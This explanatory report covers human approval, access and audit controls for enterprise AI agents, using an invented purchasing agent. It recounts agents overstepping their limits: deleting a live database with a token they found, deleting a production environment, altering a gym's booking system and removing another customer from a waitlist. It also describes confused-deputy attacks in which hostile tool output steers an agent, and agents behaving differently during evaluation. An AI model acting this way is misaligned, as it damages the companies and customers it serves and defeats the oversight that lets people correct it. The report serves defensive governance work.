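# Human approval, access and audit controls for AI agents in companies

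## What an AI agent does in a company, and the controls it meets

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal by using other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, resolve IT tickets, write code and buy supplies. Most office software is a human-initiated tool, which acts only when a person starts each operation. Examples include an order form and a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to read and send. An agent, by contrast, might receive a supplier's email at three in the morning, look up the contract, compare the price with two other offers and place an order.

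Companies already had rules about who may spend their money and change their records. Most of those rules date from when people operated the systems, and they now also apply to AI agents that use the same systems.

There is no agreed definition stricter than the one above. As a practical test, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, required a system to reliably complete at least three steps in other systems without help, choose its own tools, be able to change things as well as look them up, and handle instructions that leave details open.

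### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes an agent's usual components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. A fictional manufacturer's purchasing agent can illustrate what each component does.

The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, interprets text and produces a plan. Standing written instructions set the agent's role and limits, such as "buy from approved suppliers and prefer the lowest delivered price". Memory holds what the agent needs from earlier work, such as the price a supplier quoted in March. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as the mailbox, the supplier database and the purchasing system.

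A trigger is an event that starts the agent without a human prompt, such as an incoming email or stock falling below a set level. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat triggers as part of the system's design, alongside its goals and the information it receives. Once a person has set the trigger, anyone who can cause the event can start the agent. For an email trigger, that includes anyone who has the address.

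Once started, the agent works in a loop, which Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, sets out formally in a survey of agent designs. In the purchasing case one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent takes in an observation, here a supplier's quotation for steel brackets.
2. It retrieves whatever in its memory bears on the quotation, such as the last price paid.
3. The model proposes an action: order 500 brackets from this supplier at $8 each.
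4. Checking software compares the proposal with the required format and with any rules the company has added.
5. If the proposal passes, the software executes it, the purchasing system now holds a new order, and the agent stores the result for the next turn.

The action in the third step is usually a tool call, a single request by an agent to another system. The model only produces the text of the request, specifying the tool, supplier, quantity and price, and ordinary software sends it on. A company can therefore intervene before the request is sent. A format check can do little by itself. It rejects an order with no quantity but passes an order for 5,000 brackets when the factory needed 500, because 5,000 is a valid number.

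Xu also points out that agents are not deterministic. The same task can run differently a second time because the model samples its output and tools sometimes fail. A company therefore can't expect an agent to repeat the path it took in testing, as it could with a fixed workflow, and even many test runs may not reveal an important problem.

### What an agent can do, and how freely it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how much a person is involved.

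An agent's action-space (what it can do) and its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do) vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. In one version, the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write to anything or reach outside systems, so it has considerable autonomy but a small action-space. In another, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. Some newer agents operate a computer through its screen and browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Their action-space is close to everything the logged-in account can do, whether or not anyone has listed those actions.

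If a manager adds "never order above $5,000" to the purchasing agent's instructions, the agent becomes less likely to place a large order. But it can still place a $40,000 order if its account in the purchasing system accepts one.

On human involvement IMDA distinguishes four levels. The right-hand column applies them to the invented agent.

| Level | What the person does | In purchasing (invented) |
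|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A buyer approves each email and each order before it goes out |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent gathers and compares quotations freely; a buyer approves each order |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount | The agent places small orders alone; a buyer approves the large ones |
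| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing while the agent works; may audit afterwards | The agent places all orders; someone samples them later |

The middle two levels are more alike than their names suggest. Both stop the agent for payments, and the main difference in IMDA's examples is that one level holds every payment for approval while the other holds only those above a set amount. If that amount is low enough, the two levels work the same way, so a company that reports only "a human in the loop" has not disclosed much about which payments a person approves.

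Assigning a level to each action also makes more sense than assigning one to the whole agent. The purchasing agent could file quotations unsupervised but still need a person's approval for every change to a supplier's record. IMDA describes most company deployments as hybrids, with fixed rules for some steps and some autonomy in the rest.

### What the products on sale allow

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best public evidence of how much human involvement commercial agents have in practice. The conclusions it can support depend on how its compilers built it.

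Staufer and colleagues searched for products with language models and cross-checked the results against earlier lists, which gave them 95 candidates. A product had to meet all four criteria for agency (autonomy, complex goals, direct action on its environment, generality). It also had to show some real-world significance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. Thirty products qualified: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for their own workflows.

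The team filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, using public information up to 31 December 2025. They tried demonstrations where they could but did no experimental testing. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The team found no information for 227 fields.

Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on a five-step scale related to IMDA's four levels, from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. People are heavily involved in building an agent on an enterprise platform. They choose its triggers, permitted actions and guardrails, usually on a visual canvas. Once the agent is live, it often runs at L3 to L5. An event such as a new email or a database change starts it, and no person takes part while it carries out the task.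 Staufer and colleagues list six products with this pattern: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

Six is probably an undercount, because that list leaves out HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building agents around customer data. The team's own case study rates Breeze at L5 when data changes or other events trigger it. According to the same case study, Breeze requires approval for actions unless the person building the agent turns the requirement off. This default is sensible, but it can miss the risky case, because agents that start automatically can still run in background workflows without approval.

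On these platforms, people exercise judgment mostly at the design stage. For example, someone might decide in April what the agent may do when an email arrives in September.

The Index is a limited guide to any particular company. It records what vendors document about their products, and a customer may have set far tighter or looser controls. It leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and single-purpose agents, such as one made only for purchasing. The information is also about ten months old, and products in this market change quickly. The Index does show that well-known vendors were selling agents that start in response to events and finish without a person, and that customers could set one up without engineers.

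How many companies use such agents is harder to say, because official surveys mostly count AI of any kind. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that 51 percent of manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey had used AI in their business processes in the six months before August 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The figure excludes firms that use AI only to search for information, which makes it more meaningful than most. Use within firms was still limited, since only 7 percent of workers at the typical manufacturer using AI did so. One firm in the survey used AI for accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing it, which is close to the invented manufacturer's situation.

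The United Kingdom's official figure for business use of AI agents is already old. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that 16 percent of businesses used AI and 7 percent of those users had adopted agentic AI, or about one business in a hundred. McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies produced much higher figures, but McKinsey sells advice on AI. According to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, 40 percent of McKinsey's respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year before, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. The increase at large firms is believable,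 but "scaling" is the respondents' own description, and we can't tell from it whether anyone approves the agents' actions.

### A purchase, from request to payment

Purchasing is a good example of how an agent meets existing controls, because companies have long divided the work into steps with a check at each one. The details differ between firms, but a typical purchase of steel brackets, with invented numbers, goes as follows.

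A production planner sees that stock is low and files a request stating what the factory needs and by when. A buyer asks several suppliers for quotations and compares their prices, delivery times and terms. The buyer then issues a purchase order for 500 brackets at $8 each, for a total of $4,000. The order is the first step that can commit the company to paying, because once the supplier accepts it, the company generally owes money for the brackets that arrive.

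When the delivery comes, a warehouse clerk counts it and records a receipt for 480 brackets. The supplier's invoice, which arrives separately, is for 500. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, compares the order, the receipt and the invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match. Here the match fails by 20 brackets, or $160, and the clerk holds the invoice until somebody explains the gap. If the documents agree, or differ by less than a tolerance the company has set, the company pays the invoice in its next payment run, to the bank account in the supplier's record.

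That record deserves separate attention because every later payment to the supplier depends on it, yet it isn't part of any single purchase and nobody looks at it when ordering brackets. A false invoice costs the company one payment, while a false account number diverts every payment until the real supplier complains.

### The ordinary controls

Five controls protect this process in most companies of any size, and each leans on the others.

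An employee first logs in by proving who they are, typically with a password and a second check such as a code on a phone. From then on, the system attributes every action to that person.

Role-based permissions determine what a person can do after logging in. The company assigns rights to jobs rather than individuals, so buyers can create orders, warehouse clerks can record receipts, and accounts payable clerks can match invoices. People who change jobs should lose their old rights and gain new ones, but in practice they tend to keep the old ones too, so auditors periodically ask managers to review employees' rights.

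Spending limits by rank restrict a permission by amount. A junior buyer and a manager may both have the right to create an order, but the system releases the buyer's order only up to a certain value. Above that value, the order waits for approval from someone more senior. This caps what one person's mistake can cost and means that a second, more experienced person reviews the purchases where a mistake would be expensive.

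Separation of duties is the rule that no person or system may complete a sensitive process alone. An employee who could create a supplier, place an order with it, confirm the delivery and approve the invoice could pay a friend's company for brackets that never existed. The order, delivery record and invoice would all match, because the same employee had written or approved each of them. Dividing the steps among three people means the fraud needs accomplices. When a supplier's bank details change, usually one clerk enters the change and another confirms it by calling the supplier on a number already on file, because a number in the email requesting the change may belong to a fraudster.

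The audit log records who did what, and when. It doesn't directly prevent anything, but it lets investigators reconstruct an incident and deters employees who know their actions are logged under their names.

The other controls weaken quickly without individual logins. To apply a spending limit, the company must know who is spending and what their rank is. To enforce separation of duties, it must confirm that two approvals came from two people. A log entry under a shared account could have come from anyone in the department.

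### The invented manufacturer

The invented manufacturer's human buyers can commit up to $5,000 alone, and its managers up to $50,000. Its purchasing agent handles 400 orders a week, which would be one every six minutes over a 40-hour week, although incoming email triggers the agent, so it can also run outside working hours.

The agent reads supplier emails, compares quotations, creates orders and matches invoices. It can also propose changes to supplier bank details, for example when a supplier writes that it has changed banks. The finance department, not the agent, releases payments. But an invoice the agent has matched goes into the payment run like any other, so matching an invoice is close to deciding to pay it.

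The agent's tasks span several jobs in the human process. It does the buyer's work, part of the accounts payable clerk's, and some of the work on the supplier record. No employee at this company holds that combination of rights, because separation of duties exists to prevent it. The spending limits also leave a gap, since they apply to buyers and managers and the agent is neither. The company could give it the buyer's $5,000 limit, the limit of whichever manager owns it, or a limit of its own, but no existing rule determines which. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to autonomous agents. Its first example of how this goes wrong is a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts.

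## Why controls built for human users fail when an agent acts

The procurement agent in that example is also invented. It comes from a scenario written by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. The scenario illustrates how controls could fail together, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

In one scenario, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving an agent that handles purchasing approvals and supplier messages broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. It checks the agent's permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then takes control of a minor tool the agent uses, one considered low-risk, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the attack takes longer to discover because the logs show a trusted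 agent using permissions it really has.

The agencies call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted system that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Their scenario mixes this with takeover, which needs a different remedy. If an attacker steals an agent's credentials and acts directly, the company can cancel the credentials. A confused deputy acts for the attacker using credentials that no one has stolen, so cancelling them only stops the agent from doing its job.

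Suppose the invented manufacturer's purchasing agent uses a delivery tracker that can only look up shipping dates. The tracker's replies go into the same stream of text that the model uses to work out its next step. An attacker who controls those replies can therefore influence an agent that creates orders and proposes changes to bank details. A company that rates each tool by what it can do alone will rate the tracker as safe. It should instead rate the tool by what the agent could do after reading its output.

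### Login as evidence of intent

A login identifies the user. Companies also treat it as a sign that the user intends each request, usually without noticing, because a buyer who logs in and clicks "order" almost always means to order. When an agent uses the login, the system can accept a valid credential and carry out a request that no person has considered.

PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, lost its main database to a coding agent on 24 April 2026. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the account posted by the firm's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem on its own initiative and deleted the live database in nine seconds. Crane said that customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find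 records for people arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Railway, which hosted the database, published an account of the incident by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an API token on the user's machine. An API token is a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway's system carried out the deletion request as it would have if an engineer's script had sent it. Anyone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

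Two controls were missing: a token with narrower permissions and a delay before the deletion became final. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Much of Abdelwahab's post promotes his products, but his admissions about the token and the missing delay are easier to believe because they reflect badly on his own company.

Many companies probably have a gap like the one between Railway's website and its API. Designers put confirmations, warnings and undo buttons on the screens people use, but an agent that calls the system directly does not encounter them.

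A company's bank may still treat a login as proof that the company authorised a payment. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal alert on United States law, explains that electronic transfer rules presume consent when a consumer has given credentials to an agent, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. For commercial payments, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. The hypothetical manufacturer could therefore bear the loss even if it proved that nobody meant to make the payment.

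### Permission checked once and reused

When a company gives its buyers access rights, it relies on them to notice when circumstances change. A buyer who drafts an order at 9:30 and hears at 10:00 that the quality department has suspended the supplier won't send it, even if the system still allows her to. An agent that loads the list of approved suppliers when its run starts at 9:30 and places the order at 10:05 will act on the old list unless someone has built in a second check.

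The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that an attacker can exploit stale "allow" decisions of this kind if the system checks permissions only at start-up. In a second invented scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants it broad access with little review. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisations for account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

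Approval controls can fail without an attacker. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a consumer case from September 2026, in which Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for the tech reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask him before accepting offers, but later realised he had set the permission to "Always". Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. An employee who gave an agent standing permission to email suppliers could make the same mistake, and colleagues would have no reason to know about it.

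Permissions can also broaden as they pass between systems. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a literature survey, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid and would deliver any text to anyone. Similarly, a manager might approve 500 brackets from one supplier while the purchasing system checks only that the account may create orders.

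As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking an agent's credential blocks its next request but doesn't cancel one it has already submitted. If the connection timed out, the company may not know whether the supplier received the order.

### Permission used on someone else's behalf

Role-based permissions assume that employees use their rights for the company. When a supplier emails an accounts clerk asking to change its bank details, the clerk knows that the supplier has no authority over the record and decides what to do with the request. An agent receives its owner's instructions, the supplier's email and the results of its tools all as text, and the model can mistake the email or the tool results for its owner's instructions.

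The person making the request can also be an insider. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario in which an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, because the agent's own permissions allow it and nothing checks on whose behalf it is acting.

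Information Age's *Hackers use Meta AI to hijack Instagram accounts* reports that Meta had introduced an AI support assistant that could handle account recovery without human intervention. Outsiders asked the assistant to link their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account, and the system sent the password reset to that address. The Maine Attorney General's breach entry lists 20,225 people affected between the start of the breach on 17 April 2026 and its discovery on 31 May, an average of about 450 a day.

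Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the breach to a vulnerability in an AI-assisted recovery system. In the breach notice quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), Meta says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug in separate code, the system didn't check whether the requester's email address matched the one on file. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, were not exposed. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code path.

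News reports said hackers tricked a chatbot, but Meta attributes the incident to an ordinary bug. Meta's version is more worrying for other companies. If the assistant worked as designed, these accounts were protected by a single check outside the AI model, and that check failed. A clerk makes the same kind of check by calling a supplier on the number already on file. Human support staff also fall for false recovery requests, so the case doesn't establish that agents are easier to deceive than people. But a human team handling hundreds of these requests a day might have questioned why so many customers had new email addresses.

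### Spending limits per transaction

A limit on each order also roughly caps total spending, because people place orders slowly. A buyer can place only so many bad orders before a delivery arrives or a colleague asks a question. Splitting a large purchase into small ones to avoid a limit takes deliberate effort, and auditors look for it as a sign of fraud.

If the invented manufacturer gives its agent the buyers' limit of $5,000, the agent's 400 orders a week could commit the company to $2 million without a manager seeing any of them. If a supplier starts selling fasteners in boxes of ten, the agent might enter the number of fasteners needed as the number of boxes. Orders that should cost $450 would then cost $4,500, still under the limit. If 30 such orders went out before anyone noticed, the company would overspend by $121,500. A human buyer could make the same mistake, but the first oversized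 delivery would probably arrive before the buyer placed the thirtieth order.

The failure therefore appears late, as a crowded warehouse or a budget overrun at the end of the month. A limit on the running total would catch it sooner, but the total can be miscounted when agents delegate work. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two other agents, each with the same permission. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items.

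Retries cause a related problem. When an order times out, ordinary software resends it with the same reference number, so the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. In the bracket example, an agent could instead replace a timed-out order for 500 with one for 300 and another for 200. If the first order did go through, the factory gets 1,000 brackets and owes an extra $4,000, and a check for repeated orders misses the error because no two orders match. Zhou and Zhang offer their examples as illustrations and don't estimate how often this happens.

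### Separation of duties when one agent holds several roles

Dividing the steps of a purchase among three people works because each reads the documents separately and has something to lose. Suppose instead that one agent creates orders and also matches invoices against them. The contract price for a bracket is $8, but a supplier quotes $9.50. The agent misses the discrepancy and orders 500. When the invoice arrives at $9.50, it matches the agent's own order, so the company overpays by $750 and the invoice check finds no error. A clerk in accounts payable might also have passed the invoice, but one who had been paying $8 for years might have asked about the price.

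The warehouse clerk still counts the delivery and so catches short shipments, but nobody independently checks the prices any more.

Splitting the work between two agents with separate accounts limits what an attacker can do with one stolen credential, but it is less clear that the second agent provides a second opinion. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends dividing roles between agents, requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding human approval for high-stakes ones. If both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading quotation, and one makes an error, the other will probably make it too. The guidance also warns that a compromised agent can exploit the consensus between agents.

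The right to edit an agent's standing instructions can also defeat separation of duties, because whoever holds it can direct all the agent's roles at once. For example, a manager's own login may not let him both order from a friend's company and match its invoices, but he might be able to tell the agent to favour that company and be lenient with its paperwork. An access review that covers only the finance system could miss this, because the right to edit the instructions may be managed in another system.

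### Logs that name a user or a shared account

Investigators assume that the person named in a log entry is the one who acted. Suppose a buyer at the invented manufacturer connects the agent through her own account in April. In September, the log records that she ordered $4,750 of brackets at 3:10 on a Sunday morning. She may have placed the order herself, or the agent may have placed it, either in line with her instructions or because of an email from a stranger. The entry is identical in all three cases, and if she didn't place the order, it is up to her to show that.

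A shared account doesn't implicate the wrong person, but if three agents and an overnight accounting program all use it, the company may not be able to tell which of them acted. It may then have to shut off all four to stop one.

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, which would show which agent acted. That wouldn't have helped much in their procurement scenario, where the log entries looked legitimate because the agent's identity was trusted. For a reader to tell a genuine order from a manipulated one, the log would also need to record what started the run and whose request the agent was serving.

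After an incident involving a person, investigators can ask that person what they were thinking. Rerunning an agent is a poor substitute for that interview because the second run may take a different path. According to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, when several agents share the work, fragmented logs can also make it hard to tell which one introduced the error.

This becomes expensive when someone outside the company disputes a purchase. For example, a supplier may have shipped in good faith while the buyer insists that the agent exceeded its authority. Mondaq's legal analysis *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many such disputes will depend on who can prove what the agent was allowed to do. A log containing only a username provides very little evidence of the agent's authority.

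### Training and discipline as deterrents

Some of a company's most important controls rely on employees restraining themselves rather than on software. An employee who has completed the training and signed the policy, and who knows he could be fired for a breach, will usually hesitate before breaking a rule.

The nearest equivalent for an agent is its standing instructions. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced a statement that Crane called a confession and ITPro quotes. According to this statement, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not verified this, and had "violated every principle I was given". This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a language model asked to explain its actions will write a plausible answer whether or not it is true. But it does suggest that the agent had rules against what it did and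 that they weren't enough to prevent the deletion.

Abdelwahab also observes that a person who realises he has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes matters worse as it tries to repair the first error. He gives no figures, though a hosting company is well placed to see this happen.

Workplace rules also rely on unwritten inhibitions. Most people would be reluctant to remove a stranger from a waiting list to get into an exercise class, so employers don't need a policy against it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a notice of 11 August, discusses a news report about a personal AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Its user had approved neither action. The user was a private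 individual, but the lesson also applies to companies.

Instructions do have one advantage over staff training: a company can correct them once and every later run receives the new version, whereas some of the 30 buyers sent a memo won't read it. Writing instructions carefully improves the odds that an agent will follow them, but doesn't guarantee it. A clean trial period also calls for caution, because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

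Discipline still works on the people who build an agent, own it or approve its access. It can't make the agent itself hesitate.

### Whether existing security principles suffice

Amazon has argued, in defence of its own AI coding agent, Kiro, that incidents like these are ordinary access failures. The Financial Times attributed a December 2025 disruption of Cost Explorer to Kiro. Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes without oversight, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro reportedly had operator-level permissions, and no rule required a second engineer to review its work.

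In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and brought no customer inquiries. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, but The Decoder reports that the paper quoted a senior AWS employee as saying there had been at least two.

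Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* answers that a person could have made this error, but an agent did. That is a weak rebuttal, because one outage isn't enough evidence to judge whether agents make such errors more often than engineers do.

The three incidents here make a strong case for existing security principles. A token with narrower access would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the live database. A correctly configured role, or a second engineer, would probably have stopped Kiro. Meta needed to compare two email addresses. Security teams knew all of this long before AI agents existed. Even people who think agents are something new tend to recommend familiar controls. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent is "a new kind of identity", but he recommended giving it its own account, minimal permissions, a baseline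 of normal behaviour and a real-time audit trail.

The six agencies want companies to manage agents within established cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. They also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. A company can therefore use its existing security discipline for AI, but it needs to change some of the mechanisms. For instance, the agencies ask for a fresh check of identity and permission on every request, which would frustrate a human buyer.

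The argument that strictly applying these controls is enough has three problems. First, it is hard to say what strict application would be. The principle of least privilege gives each user only the access that a task requires. Zhou and Zhang observe that for an agent, this depends on how it does the task, which may not be settled when someone grants the access. An agent comparing suppliers' quotations, for example, could do so inside the company's own systems or send them to an outside analysis service. Either method would work, but only the second requires permission to disclose the suppliers' prices. A company could limit that permission to the minimum the service needs and still grant more access than the task requires.

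Second, least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the permissions it still has. An agent that buys fasteners needs permission to order them, and the 30 oversized orders required no other permission. Published incidents probably understate this problem, because a slow overspend usually doesn't make the news the way a deleted database does. After an accident, people can also always name a principle that would have prevented it.

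The third difficulty is that strict controls limit what a company can use an agent for. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That rules out a purchasing agent that proposes changes to bank details, so a company that followed the advice to the letter would give up much of what it wanted the agent for. Many companies will use agents for riskier tasks anyway. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, their AI policies will not cover this use adequately, because they were written for AI that recommends something and a person who decides what to do about it.

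So the old principles explain the known incidents well, but several mechanisms that companies use to apply those principles need improvement. The controls fall roughly into the following groups.

| Control | Does it carry over? | What matters with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal access | Yes | Set it for the task, before the agent picks a method that needs more |
| Confirming bank details through a number on file | Yes | The agent must not be able to skip the call or supply the number |
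| Delay or undo for destructive actions | Yes | It must cover direct requests between systems as well as screens |
| Role-based permissions | With changes | Check them at each action |
| Spending limits | With changes | Count totals across agents and retries |
| Separation of duties | With changes | Separate the judgment as well as the accounts, and include whoever edits the instructions |
| Audit logs | With changes | Record the trigger and whose request the agent was serving |
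| Login as proof that a person intended the action | No | It proves only that the credential was valid |
| Username in a log as proof of who decided | No | The named person may have known nothing about it |
| Rules given to the user as proof of compliance | No | An agent can restate a rule that it has just broken |

Logins, usernames and written rules are still worth keeping despite the problems in the last three rows. If an agent shares an account, for example, the company can't cut it off without cutting off everything else that uses that account. But it would be a mistake to keep accepting these controls as evidence that a person meant an order to happen.

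## Finding the agents already in use

A company can only fix the controls around agents it knows about. The invented manufacturer knows about its purchasing agent because its purchasing department set it up. It may have other agents that neither IT nor finance knows about, and some of them may already take part in the same purchases.

### How agents arrive

An AI agent can start as a plugin, a no-code workflow, a setting in rented software or a quick script, as well as through the purchase or project that companies often expect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security research, points out these less expected routes in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026).

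Engineers build some agents in-house by connecting a model to the company's systems for a particular job, perhaps as a trial. People come to depend on these agents, but the security and finance teams may not know about them.

Low-code tools let people who can't program build a workflow by linking boxes on a screen. At the invented manufacturer, a production planner could spend an afternoon linking the stock report to an AI model and her mailbox to send suppliers a price request whenever stock runs low. This workflow is an agent if the model decides which suppliers to contact and what to ask them without anyone prompting it, though she would probably call it a shortcut.

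Coding assistants run on staff machines and can do much more than write code. IMDA's framework describes one, Tencent's CodeBuddy, as having access to files, terminal commands and outside services. Such an assistant can often reach whatever its user can, as well as any keys left on the machine. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found and used such a key.

Suppliers can also add agents to software the company already has. Suppose the manufacturer bought accounts payable software that acted only when a person started a task, and a later update adds an assistant that resolves invoice discrepancies by itself. The product's name and price stay the same, so nobody has an obvious reason to review it.

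Finally, suppliers and customers also run agents. The company can't inspect these agents, but they email it and log in to its supplier portal. At a London conference in September 2026, Rob Price, co-founder of the agent company Futuria, said that businesses give far less thought to other organisations' agents than to their own, according to an account on Mondaq. If a supplier's sales agent answers the purchasing agent's emails, the two could agree on an order for brackets overnight without anyone at either company reading the emails.

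### Six ways to look

Drata's *The Complete Guide to Discovering AI Agents in Your Organization* recommends running several searches in parallel because no single one finds every agent. Drata sells software for this purpose, but the advice makes sense because different agents leave different evidence. The costs in this table are rough judgments and will vary with company size.

| Method | Finds | Misses | Cost |
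|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and expense records | Products the company pays for, including subscriptions on staff cards | Free tools, features added at no charge, agents built on existing accounts | Low: someone in finance reads through a year of payments |
| Software settings | Agent features that are switched on, and often who switched them on | Products nobody checks, and features only the supplier can see | Low per product, but it recurs with every major update |
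| Access grants and service accounts | Programs with their own access to company systems, and what they may do there | Agents using a person's login or a shared account | Moderate: the records exist, but tracing each account to an owner is slow |
| Traffic to AI models | Programs on the company network that contact known model providers | Agents on suppliers' servers, models the company hosts itself, work on other networks | High without existing monitoring, and somebody must interpret the results |
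| Scans of staff machines | Coding assistants, browser extensions, scripts and stored keys | Personal devices, and agents that run entirely online | High: software on every machine, and staff concerns about privacy |
| Walking through a process | What people really do, including workarounds and contact with outside agents | Anything the participants don't know or won't admit | High per process: several people's time, but no special software |

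Expense records are a good place to start because they are easy to check, but they show little about what a product does. A $30 monthly charge looks the same whether it pays for a chatbot or an agent that can send email.

Access records are more informative. An access grant records that someone allowed one program to use another system, usually by clicking "Allow". A service account is a login created for software. Either will show what a program may do, but only if the program has its own access, and many agents don't. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the security company Aembit. In that survey, 43 percent said their organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31 percent said theirs let agents operate under a person's identity. Some organisations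 did both. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68 percent of organisations in the same survey couldn't clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity.

If an agent uses a buyer's login, the timing of activity on the account may reveal it. Orders placed while the buyer was on holiday, or every six minutes through the night, are worth asking about.

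It is hard to tell agents from chatbots in network traffic, because both contact the same model providers. A steady flow of requests at night suggests that a program is running without a person, but that program could be an ordinary batch job that summarises documents rather than an agent. AI features in a supplier's software usually don't appear in the company's own traffic, because the supplier's servers contact the model.

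A scan of staff machines can find both agents and the keys they might pick up. Removing those keys is worthwhile even if no agent has used them. The company should tell staff what the scan collects, and in some countries it may have to consult staff representatives before running it.

To walk through a process, an interviewer follows one real piece of work with the people who do it, asking at each step who or what did it, what started it, and what happens when that person is away. A buyer may mention that one supplier now replies within seconds at any hour, possibly because the supplier uses an agent, which a scan of the company's own systems would not show. Staff will keep quiet about unapproved tools if they expect punishment, so it helps to announce a period when they can declare them safely.

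A company that has recorded its agents may still not have one place to look them up. Another Cloud Security Alliance report, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* (2026), found agent registries scattered across identity systems, custom databases, internal service lists and outside platforms. Someone has to combine these registries, and the same agent may have a different name in each.

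### Searching one purchase

Suppose the invented manufacturer follows an order for 500 brackets from request to payment. All the findings here are invented too.

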